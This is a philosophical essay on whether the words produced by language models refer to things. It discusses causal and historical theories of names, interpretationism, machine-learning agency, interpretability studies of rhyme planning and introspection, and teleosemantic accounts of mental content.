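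Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other main objection is that, because models learn to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs a model had would be about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention would be to predict the next one. They treat human feedback as another way of specifying the correct continuation, but preference tuning compares whole responses and does not specify a correct next token.

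Even in pre-training, a model's states can carry information about more than the text it is trained to predict. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text about it. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, although the model had never received a picture or description of the board. A sceptic can reply that the moves determine the position on an Othello board, whereas sentences about Canberra do not determine what the city is like. The experiment still shows that we cannot infer what a model encodes from what its training rewards.

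### A name that no training text contains

If the model has no intentions of its own, its words might still inherit their reference from human text, roughly as a photocopy does. Lederman and Mahowald defend this idea for most of what models produce, but they also raise what they call the novel reference problem. They told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model produced the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who "played a critical role in the French Revolution", was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt of 1794 that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. If nobody in the training text had called Robespierre by that name, the model cannot have copied the reference.

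In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe the picture. The parts did not exist until the model drew them.

On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a certain thing. If the model had such an intention, the problem would disappear. Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether some human being's intention could do the job instead:

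- **Raters.** Their intentions might enter through RLHF. But Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without RLHF could do the task well enough for their new names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **Developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker had a general intention about what its readings would mean. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if new names referred only in the chatbot's output.
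- **Users.** The person who asks for a new name may intend it to refer to whoever the text describes. But a program that strings words together at random could produce the same prompt by chance.
- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this option the most promising. Their worry is that it lets in too much. If a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have produced an English word.

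Most of these replies describe a possible case in which the human intention is missing and the name still seems to refer. They do not show that the intention played no part in fixing reference in the actual case, where a user had asked for a new name for a real person. Different intentions might fix reference in different cases.

The surrounding description could also fix the reference, since it consists of familiar words. But it would not do so very precisely, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the model had already settled on Robespierre when it printed "Marion Starlight", that would determine which man the name refers to. If it had not, the text would have to determine this, and perhaps nothing would. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that such new names do not refer.

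### Being well explained by intentions

Lederman and Mahowald connect the problem to interpretationism, a view they associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that are easy to work out and cover many circumstances we can specify in advance. The claim that an apple wants to fall explains little, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to. If a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, stop after several and perhaps want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out in practice from the physics of her atoms.

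The same reasoning applies to a language model. If a user writes that Lu is a professor of French history, the model is likely to add that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can predict this easily by supposing that the model believes what the user wrote, but not by calculating with its parameters. Similarly, we can predict its answers to further questions about Starlight by supposing that it intends "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, the success of these predictions is evidence that the model has the intention, and the intention explains why the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that this is some evidence, and only for attitudes in a thin sense that involves neither consciousness nor much intelligence.

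Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that "Marion Starlight" has only ersatz meaning, in which case there is no reference to explain. They can also reject interpretationism, because on their account implicit intentions depend on what goes on inside the speaker.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think printing text is enough for action, since a person whose life consisted entirely of text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite a 2024 study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents are a better case because they divide a task into parts, write the code, run tests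 and change the plan when something fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein also list complications. Users set the goals of these agents, and each session starts without memory of the last. Training methods such as RLHF may produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. They worry most about instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. One reply is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation.

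These worries count more against lasting desires than against an intention to refer, which need only last as long as the exchange. Someone who forgot every conversation overnight could still refer to Canberra, and so could someone who named the city only because a quizmaster had asked. Drift within the exchange would be more damaging, for example if "Marion Starlight" stood for Robespierre at first but had Saint-Just's date of birth ten questions later.

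### Does reward make an agent?

Intentions belong to agents, and the method of training may affect whether a system is one. Machine learning researchers call reinforcement learning systems "agents" but do not usually call image classifiers that. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that this usage marks a real difference. He compares AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games. During training, AlexNet receives the correct label after each image, and its answer does not affect which image comes next. DQN receives only the change in its score as feedback, and its move affects the next screen, so a move that earns nothing may still be necessary for a high score later.

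DQN deals with this by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, the learning program adjusts this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a move with an estimate of 2 earns no reward, but the best next action has an estimate of 10. If γ is 0.9, the expression equals 7, so the move's estimate goes up. Over many games, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier moves that led to it.

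Butlin proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce outputs because of their contribution to later success. The learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and it must promote reward over a whole episode of interaction. Pre-training does not meet this condition, because the training text determines what comes next regardless of what the model predicts. When the model later generates text, each new token becomes part of its input, but the model has not learned to exploit this.

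Preference tuning is harder to classify. Butlin mentions InstructGPT as a model refined by reinforcement learning but does not say whether it is an agent. In the simplest form of RLHF, the model receives a prompt, produces one response and gets one score, and the episode ends. If the whole response is a single action, this resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several options earns the highest reward and its choices never change its situation. Butlin denies that systems for solving such problems are generally agents.

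If each token is an action, the model's situation changes with every token, and an early token can be valuable for what it allows later. Training then resembles Monte Carlo control, a method that records the total reward following each action and comes to favour the actions with the highest average reward. Butlin considers this enough for agency, even if the system does not represent where its actions lead. Butlin seems to have later favoured treating each token as an action. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise a 2024 paper in which Butlin accepts chatbots tuned with RLHF as agents, but with the reservation that their training covers single prompts rather than conversations.

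A model trained with DPO appears not to be an agent by Butlin's test, because DPO uses recorded pairs of responses, so nothing the model produces during training affects its later inputs. Yet DPO and RLHF aim at the same ideal solution. Two models could match in the probability they give to every response, and only the one trained with RLHF would count as an agent. Butlin accepts this kind of result, arguing that a system trained by supervised learning to mimic an agent is not itself an agent. But if reference required an intention and an intention required agency, whether "Canberra" referred to the city would depend on which of the two methods the developers had used, which is hard to believe.

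Agency of this kind also falls far short of an intention to refer. Butlin says the account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. DQN qualifies as an agent, but it does not refer to anything when it moves a joystick.

### Planning a rhyme

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give another reason for their view, one that researchers can partly test. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops at West 4th Street, and that this is near NYU. She could word her answer in many ways, all with the same meaning. A model, by contrast, draws each token partly at random, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it has no underlying thought that gives the candidate tokens a common meaning.

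Work on rhyme shows that a model can represent something about how a line will end before writing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how internal features contribute to the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a concept or a kind of word. In an example from Anthropic's summary, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the second is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was active at the start of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model ended the line with "jaguar". When they left the rhyme feature active and suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit".

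Later studies looked at more models and more couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) altered activations at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. It also changed a model's answer to a question by altering the model's state at the end of the question, which is closer to Sita's case. Its measures of planning rose with model size and with instruction tuning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and kept another 200 for validation. The probes could predict the second rhyming word from the model's state at the line break, but only in larger models. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it.

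Models can also rhyme without planning much. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a model begins the second line of a couplet with little planning. About halfway through the line, features for being near the end of a line become active, and the model then retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first line. A good couplet is therefore poor evidence of a plan unless researchers also examine what happened inside the model.

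When a model does plan ahead, the plan shows that its state can constrain its words well before it prints them. But a plan to print "rabbit" is not yet an intention to refer to rabbits. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced it with a word that sounded similar but had nothing to do with rabbits.

### Words put in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model can tell when it has said a word it did not mean to say, as people usually can. They wrote an unlikely word into a Claude model's reply, as if the model had produced it, and then asked about it. The model typically answered that the word was unintentional. When the researchers also added a vector for the word's concept to the model's activations at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Adding the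 vector after the word did not make Claude Opus 4.1 apologise for it less often.

The timing matters because, if the model were only rereading the conversation and judging whether the word fitted, a hidden state present before the word should make no difference. The result suggests that the model's answer depends partly on whether its earlier states match the output, which resembles the link between an inner representation and behaviour in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions. However, the model had not produced the word in either condition, so it was wrong when it called the word intentional. It therefore seems to detect whether an earlier state matches the word rather than whether that state caused it.

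*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models recognise and react to their own generations after the later stages of training. In one experiment, researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50 per cent chance that they had written the start of its reply. The model had to answer a question and then judge whether the researchers had written the opening. The instructions suggested looking for an abrupt change of style or an opening that did not sound like the model's own. A model could do well by recognising its own style. Success of that kind would be weaker evidence about intentions than the result of the experiment with the added vector.

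### From a planned word to an intended referent

An intention to refer to Canberra should depend on the city rather than the word. If researchers prevented a model with that intention from printing "Canberra", it should use another description of the city, such as "the capital of Australia", rather than a similar-sounding name. Its state should be different when "Canberra" means the jet bomber. A model that had introduced the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre should keep using it for him and correct a later statement about "Marion Starlight" that was true only of Saint-Just. The rhyme experiments do not test any of this, because a rhyme depends on the sound of a word.

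Passing such tests would probably satisfy an interpretationist, but it would not satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They could say that a state linking "Canberra" with "the capital of Australia" only records which expressions go together, and that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations. They also expect a speaker to have implicit beliefs about what words mean, and they deny that an implicit intention can be a process that people are wholly unaware of, like digestion.

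But patterns of activity in Sita's brain, considered on their own, would also have infinitely many interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that her concept of a bat is about bats, and use that concept to explain her implicit intention. Their case against the model therefore depends on the prior question of how an inner state comes to be about anything. If a model had a state about Canberra and that state led it to print the name, it would have much of what they count as an implicit intention in Sita.

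## Reference inherited from the text a model is trained on

In Kripke's causal theory of names, speakers pass a name on from its first use. Such a theory explains how a word can be about something without relying much on what goes on inside the person using it. Someone who hears the name of the physicist Richard Feynman can then use it to refer to him, even if they could not tell him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, and have forgotten where they heard the name. It is enough that the chain of uses leads back to Feynman.

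Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides the theory into two parts. Reference-fixing happens when someone first gives a thing its name, either in its presence or by stipulating that the name will stand for whatever fits a description. Reference-transmission happens when others hear the name and keep using it in the same way. A text-only model has never been in contact with Canberra, so it could not have named the city by pointing to it. It could in principle introduce a name by description. But nearly all the names a model prints are already in use, so the main question is whether it can join an existing chain of transmission.

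### A model that read what Luke read

Luke's text message credited Peano with Gödel's theorem. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke had only just learned the name from a short article that contained nothing but this false claim. Suppose a model is trained on the same article and produces the same sentence. If its "Peano" fails to refer, the reason cannot be that it has too little information about Peano, because Luke has no more.

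Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the common objection that a model receives only strings of characters, and that strings alone do not determine what they refer to. They argue that the strings in the training text have histories. People wrote "Peano" because others had already used that name for Peano. This history determines what Luke's word refers to, even though he has no access to it either and wrongly assumes that it leads back to whoever proved the theorem.

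Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so the speaker's word "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam explained this partly by the history of the word and partly by the fact that ordinary speakers defer to experts.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to hold normal conversations, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case suggests that reference does not require sensory contact with the world. But Izzy has a human mind, so a sceptic who objects to the model's lack of intentions can accept that Izzy refers and still deny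 that the model does. Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether a model belongs to our speech community. They take its apparently ordinary use of language as some evidence that it does, but do not claim to have a decisive argument.

### Can design replace an intention?

Kripke held that someone learning a name must intend to keep its reference. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and looks for something else that could do the job of this intention. People mostly use names automatically, so once they have learned a name, it is enough that they do not intend to use it differently. But when they first learn it, something has to ensure that they continue the existing practice. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that design does it in models, because developers build them to apply words just as the training texts do. This happens mainly in pre-training.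 Koch allows that the argument would not apply to a system that engineers trained to depart from human usage.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that the names refer but finds this argument needlessly controversial. Models build vectors from statistics about words, and people do not appear to learn words that way. Models also use words differently, since a text-only model cannot look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can. Green adds that if someone said they did not intend to refer to anyone by "Barack Obama", we would doubt that they had referred to Obama, even though they had no intention of using the name differently.

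Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim was about what developers build models to do, and that a model can continue a practice by different means from a person. Referring also does not require every ability that speakers have, since someone who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name. This seems right, and the causal theory already allows people to refer to things they could not recognise. Green's point about the speaker who denies any intention is harder to answer, but it concerns people, who normally have such intentions. Its implications for a system that never has any are less clear.

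Green's own proposal uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a certain grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") without knowing what it means but with a sense of which word is the noun and which is the verb. "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Dust that settled into the same letters would contain no words, because grammar played no part in how it settled. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings. Unlike a theory of names, the proposal also covers words such as "and" and "every".

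Koch replies that a phatic act requires an intention. A speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go". Koch also argues that grammatical ability is too general to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happened to be called that, Koch would not have referred to that person. Green could require that the speaker get the word from the language instead of inventing it, as presumably happened with the Swahili sentence. But this would bring back the chain of uses that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

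Wheeler (2025) takes a third view in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denying that a model's uses of names are links in human chains of communication but holding that its outputs can still be true or false. The paper connects reference in language models to design intention.

### A name with millions of bearers

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Koch and remove intentions from the theory. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a speaker keeps a mental file of information for each name, and the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, even if some of it is false. Cappelen and Dever propose that an AI system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training.

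Even Luke's case is hard to settle with this principle. His file for "Peano" contains only the false claim from the article. The source of that information could be Peano, because the article used his name, or Gödel, because the claim is a garbled report of what Gödel did.

Names shared by many people raise a more general problem. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has only one vector for the name, and that this vector may have no dominant source. If a famous boxer were the dominant source, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

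Attention adjusts the vector for a name to its context, as it does for "bat", so a model could keep information about the boxer separate from information about other people. But the bank's customer may not appear in the training text. The principle is based only on information from training, so it would assign the name to the wrong person or to nobody.

A theory based on chains can handle this case. The customer's parents gave him the name, the bank recorded it, the bank's program put it in the prompt, and the model repeated it. On Koch's view, a model can pick up a name from a message in this way, but the reference lasts only as long as the chat, because most models do not add prompts to their training data. Green discusses the name "Aristotle", which belongs to both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis would usually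 show which man a sentence is about. When the context does not single out one chain, there may be no fact of the matter about which man the name refers to, but the same is sometimes true when people use a name.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a deeper worry, that most effects do not represent their causes. A dent in a car is not about the lamp post that made it. A defender of causal chains can answer that the word "Canberra", unlike a dent, already had a use in a language before the model was trained on it. But the vectors inside the model had no such prior use, so the causal theory of names can explain how a model's words refer while leaving open whether its internal states are about anything.

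### Photocopiers and libraries

If a model's words get their reference from human text, the model resembles a device for passing on what people have written. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. The writer Ted Chiang compares prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling the text that follows them.

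Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word in the 423rd copy of the book also refers to him, but derivatively, because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a page blew into a faulty photocopier and the machine copied it by accident, the names on the copy would still refer.

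Unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences. To explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies single words at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together only by chance. They then consider a program that takes in a whole sentence and replaces each name with another from its text. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". They judge this sentence to be false, and so meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of what it receives.

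Preserving grammar would not be enough, because a grammatical sentence can make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility, where a string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. They test a model's sensitivity to intelligibility by asking whether it would reliably produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Current models seem to meet both conditions. On this account, a model's words inherit their meanings from the training text, and its sensitivity to intelligibility makes the sentences it builds from them meaningful.

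### Changing what every word means

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson meant something by the original and the copier left it largely unchanged. A photograph of an ant's trail would have no more meaning than the trail. But they deny that models preserve meaning as copiers do, and they support this with a thought experiment.

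The people who wrote the training text could have spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If all the statistical properties of the text were the same, the model would plausibly learn exactly the same parameters and give exactly the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

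Describing such a language takes some care, because what people write depends on what they mean and on what the world is like. Suppose that in English* "Canberra" names Sydney and "capital" means "oldest city". Speakers of English* would then have good reason to write "The capital of Australia is Canberra", since Sydney is Australia's oldest city. With enough changes of this kind, they might write all the same sentences as we do.

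In the thought experiment, two models have identical parameters, but one was trained on English and the other on English*. If reference depended only on a model's present state, "Canberra" would have to refer to the same thing in both models' outputs, and nothing would make that thing Canberra rather than Sydney. If reference depends on history, the first model's "Canberra" can refer to Canberra and the second's to Sydney, even though the models are identical.

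The same thing happens with people in Putnam's Twin Earth example, which Mandelkern and Linzen use to introduce this kind of theory. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets had no beliefs that distinguished the two liquids, but "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

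Another weakness of the test is that photocopiers would fail it too. A copier makes the same marks from a page of English as from an identical page of English*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye nonetheless accept that photocopies have meaning, so insensitivity to meaning cannot be what makes a model's output meaningless. People who speak English* can also understand their own text, so the test changes what the text means without making it unintelligible.

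A better test would compare English text with gibberish that, by an enormous coincidence, had the same statistics. The resulting models would again be identical, but on a historical view, the first model's names would refer and the second's would not. This case counts against the claim that a model is sensitive to intelligibility itself. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that a copier responds to features of the ink, and that this does not matter as long as it reliably turns words into words. They could say the same about a model that responds to statistics. It remains disputed whether that reliability is enough, or whether the model must also grasp something about what the words mean.

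### Words in a public language

Whether "Canberra" refers to the city in a model's output is a question about a word, and a word belongs to a public language that existed before its present user. Theories of public language may therefore be a better guide to this question than theories of how a mental state comes to have content, which are the starting point for many arguments about models.

In his later work, Gareth Evans explained names by naming practices. A naming practice is a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the bearer of a name. Producers have dealings with the bearer and can add information to the practice. Consumers use the name by relying on information that ultimately comes from producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the philosopher's name "Aristotle", and we refer to him with it just as much as people who knew him did.

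In Evans's terms, a text-only model would be a consumer of every name it uses, since it depends completely on people who have had contact with the things it names. This dependence is part of what troubles the sceptic, but it does not stop a consumer's words from referring. However, Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice. To apply his account to a model without intentions, we would have to drop this condition, as Koch drops Kripke's intention condition.

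Ruth Millikan's account of conventional signs requires less of the speaker. On her account, a sign's function is the useful effect that explains why people keep reproducing it. People keep using sentences that state facts, for instance, because such sentences often give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence keeps this function even when the hearer doesn't believe it. The ant's line in the sand has no such function, because the ant did not copy anything. A model prints a word because people used it in similar contexts, so the word's usefulness to them helps explain why it appears in the model's output.

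A much simpler program, which chose each word by looking only at the previous one, would also print words because people had used them, but its choices would reflect far less of what made those words useful. On Millikan's account, this program may therefore differ from a language model only in degree. That is acceptable for single words, since even the random copying program could print a "Shakespeare" that refers to the poet.

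### History and inner structure

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five standard positions and defends a sixth. The classification separates reference from inferential meaning, which consists of relations between expressions. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle, for example, is knowledge of inferential meaning. On every position in the table except the first, models have at least inferential meaning.

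| Position | Do the words of a model trained only on text refer? | What reference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | Nothing in the model or its training |
| Inferential meaning only | No | Nothing in the model or its training |
| Inner structure | Yes | Similarity between the model's representations and the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | The history of the words |
| Feedback | No, but a chatbot's can | Learning from people's responses |
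| Søgaard | Yes | Both inner structure and history |

The evidence for inner structure comes from comparing models. Models trained on different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by matching the arrangements, without any translated examples. Text models and image models also have similar structures. Søgaard calls reference to another representation "weak" and reference to the world "strong", and claims evidence only for the weak kind. This leaves Harnad's problem partly unsolved, because matching a text model's vector for "dog" with an image model's vector connects the text vector to dogs only if the image vector is already about dogs.

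Søgaard objects that relying on chains alone is too permissive. Two models might train on the same text from different random starting points and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of the name "Benny". Their training text has the same history, but the first model seems to understand the sentence better. It probably does, but the word "door" can still refer to doors in both outputs, just as Luke's "Peano" refers to someone about whom Luke understands almost nothing.

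Søgaard also argues against the view that reference begins with feedback. If a pre-trained model were already so good that training on feedback left its parameters unchanged, the versions before and after that training would be identical. Yet on that view only copies of the later one would refer, which Søgaard finds absurd. The Twin Earth case suggests that it isn't always absurd for identical systems to differ in reference because of their histories, but it is much odder for reference to depend on a stage of training that changed nothing.

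The combined view is somewhat plausible, since different words may get their reference in different ways. Søgaard suggests that structure is the more natural explanation for colours, and chains for proper names. Luke's case supports this for names, because the information in his article fits Gödel, so structure alone would make "Peano" refer to the wrong man. Structure may do better at ruling out strange interpretations like those in English*. Søgaard requires the relations in a model's representation of the world to be recognisable, such as distance in space or time, and many arbitrary reinterpretations would not preserve these.

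### Could a rater's correction be a new naming?

If the chain of uses is enough, "Canberra" refers to the city in the output of a model that has only been through pre-training. Likewise, George W. Bush's name would already have referred to him when the pre-trained Llama model produced it. Feedback would then act on words that already refer. A rater who rejects "The capital of Australia is Sydney" does so because it is a false statement about Sydney. Training on that judgement makes the sentence less likely, but doesn't change which city "Sydney" or "Canberra" refers to.

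If the chain is not enough, the rater's correction does not seem to start a new one, because choosing between two strings is unlike either of the ways of fixing reference that Koch describes. The rater does not show the model the city, as a parent shows a child a tree by pointing at it and saying "No, that's a beech". The rater also does not stipulate that "Canberra" will stand for whatever fits a description, because the rater is using a name that already has a bearer.

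If a rater gave something a new name, the model would also have to take over that name from the rater. If the model could not take over the name from the training text because it did not intend to use it as others do, it would not intend to use it as the rater does either. Feedback could help only if the problem had a different cause, for instance if the model had learned to use the name inconsistently and the corrections made its use more stable.

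Feedback can, however, move a model from one chain to another. Suppose a company calls one of its meeting rooms "Canberra", and its raters prefer responses that treat Canberra as a room with twelve seats. After enough training, the name in the model's responses to employees would plausibly refer to the room. But the company's staff named the room before any rater judged a response, so the ratings pass on a reference that the staff had already given the name.

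Other causal theories give later events a larger role. Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding, without anyone intending the change. Michael Devitt holds that a name can have many groundings, so later encounters with its bearer also help to fix its reference. On this view, a rater who lives in Canberra and checks responses against the city might add a grounding. But as Koch explains Devitt's theory, reference depends on which object grounds the thoughts that lead a speaker to use the name. The rater's contact with Canberra would therefore count only if it shaped whatever state in the model plays the part of those thoughts and leads the model to print the word.

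## How learning can give a state a function and a content

A word can get its reference from the people who used it before. An activation pattern inside a model has no earlier users, so if it is about Canberra, something else must make it so. The same is true of activity in a frog's nerve cell. Philosophers who try to explain content without assuming any prior meaning usually start with what causes such a state, then add what the state has done for the animal.

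### A state that could never be wrong

If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken, because each apparent mistake just adds to what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Cats often cause this person's CAT state, but this time paper has caused it. On this view, the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person was right.

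Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives a state a content with an "or" in it when the state should be about only one thing. The problem arises even when nobody has made a mistake. If Mick's talk of his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, the theory implies that Scott's CAT state is about cats or talk of dogs.

Correlations inside a language model have the same limitation. A state might become active when a text is about Canberra and occasionally when a question about Sydney mentions a parliament. Researchers could measure how often each happens, but they could not determine from the frequencies alone whether the second case is an error or whether the state represents Australian cities with a parliament.

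One possible repair, counting only what causes the state in good conditions such as daylight and full attention, has two problems. "Full attention" already describes a mental state, and the explanation is circular if good conditions are those in which only cats cause the state. Teleosemantic theories, on which content depends on selected functions, instead base the standard of correctness on the state's history.

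### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, and pumping is therefore the heart's selected function. An organ can have a function that it cannot perform. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a gland too diseased to secrete it still has that function, because the function depends on what earlier glands did.

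Selected functions make misrepresentation possible. If a state has the function of occurring when a cat is present, and it occurs when only paper is present, it has failed. The standard for failure comes from the state's history, so nobody has to have intended the state to stand for cats.

An item can, however, persist because of an effect that is not its function. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed roughly that an item's function is whatever effect explains why the item is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out is not its function. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, adds the case of a stick in a stream that creates a backwash, which holds the stick against a rock. Ruth Millikan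 and Karen Neander independently concluded that a function requires selection, meaning that the effect must have helped the item prevail over some alternative. The leak does not meet this requirement because it had no alternative to prevail over.

### One frog, four theories

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which usually gets it something to eat. A state of its visual system links seeing such a thing to snapping at it. The frog will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter tosses past it. In that case, the state has misrepresented the pellet if it represents food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things.

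Fodor argued that functions fixed by selection cannot determine whether a frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. In a pond where all the small, dark, moving things are flies, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so we can describe the function either way. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's thumping always accompanies its pumping, for example, but did nothing to preserve hearts. This reply does not settle the frog's case, because the speck's look triggered the snap and its nutrients fed the frog, so both properties contributed to selection.

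Neander makes the same point about an antelope gene that alters the shape of haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, so the antelopes can graze on richer pasture higher up, which improves their health and chances of reproducing. Natural selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Theories of content therefore need a further principle to determine which part of such a chain matters.

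For Millikan, the content of a state depends on what the users of the state need. The frog's prey-catching system uses the visual state to do its job of feeding the frog. In the past, the system succeeded only when the state coincided with food where the frog snapped. Millikan concludes that the state represents frog food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has a false representation. The state need not have been reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to explain why the system survived. Gravity was also necessary for a successful snap, but it is not part of the content because it does not vary with the state.

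Critics reply that Millikan's principle makes the content too specific. A meal would not have helped a frog if the fly was infected or a hungry crow was nearby. The state might then have to represent uninfected food with no crow around, which is implausible for a frog's visual system.

Neander looks instead at what evolution selected the mechanism that produces the state to respond to. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients, and natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. On this theory the state represents something small, dark and moving, so it is correct about the pellet. It can still be wrong, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay region of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

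The mechanism also responds to light travelling from the speck to the eye, so Neander must explain why the state does not represent the light. She answers that responding to the light was a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary species, the kimu, shows how much these theories differ. The kimu cannot see colour until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause and that they enjoy having. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see something red, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state represents red by Neander's principle but the absence of snorf by Millikan's, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, and asks how else a tortoise could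 represent something as food, since it cannot see whether something is nutritious.

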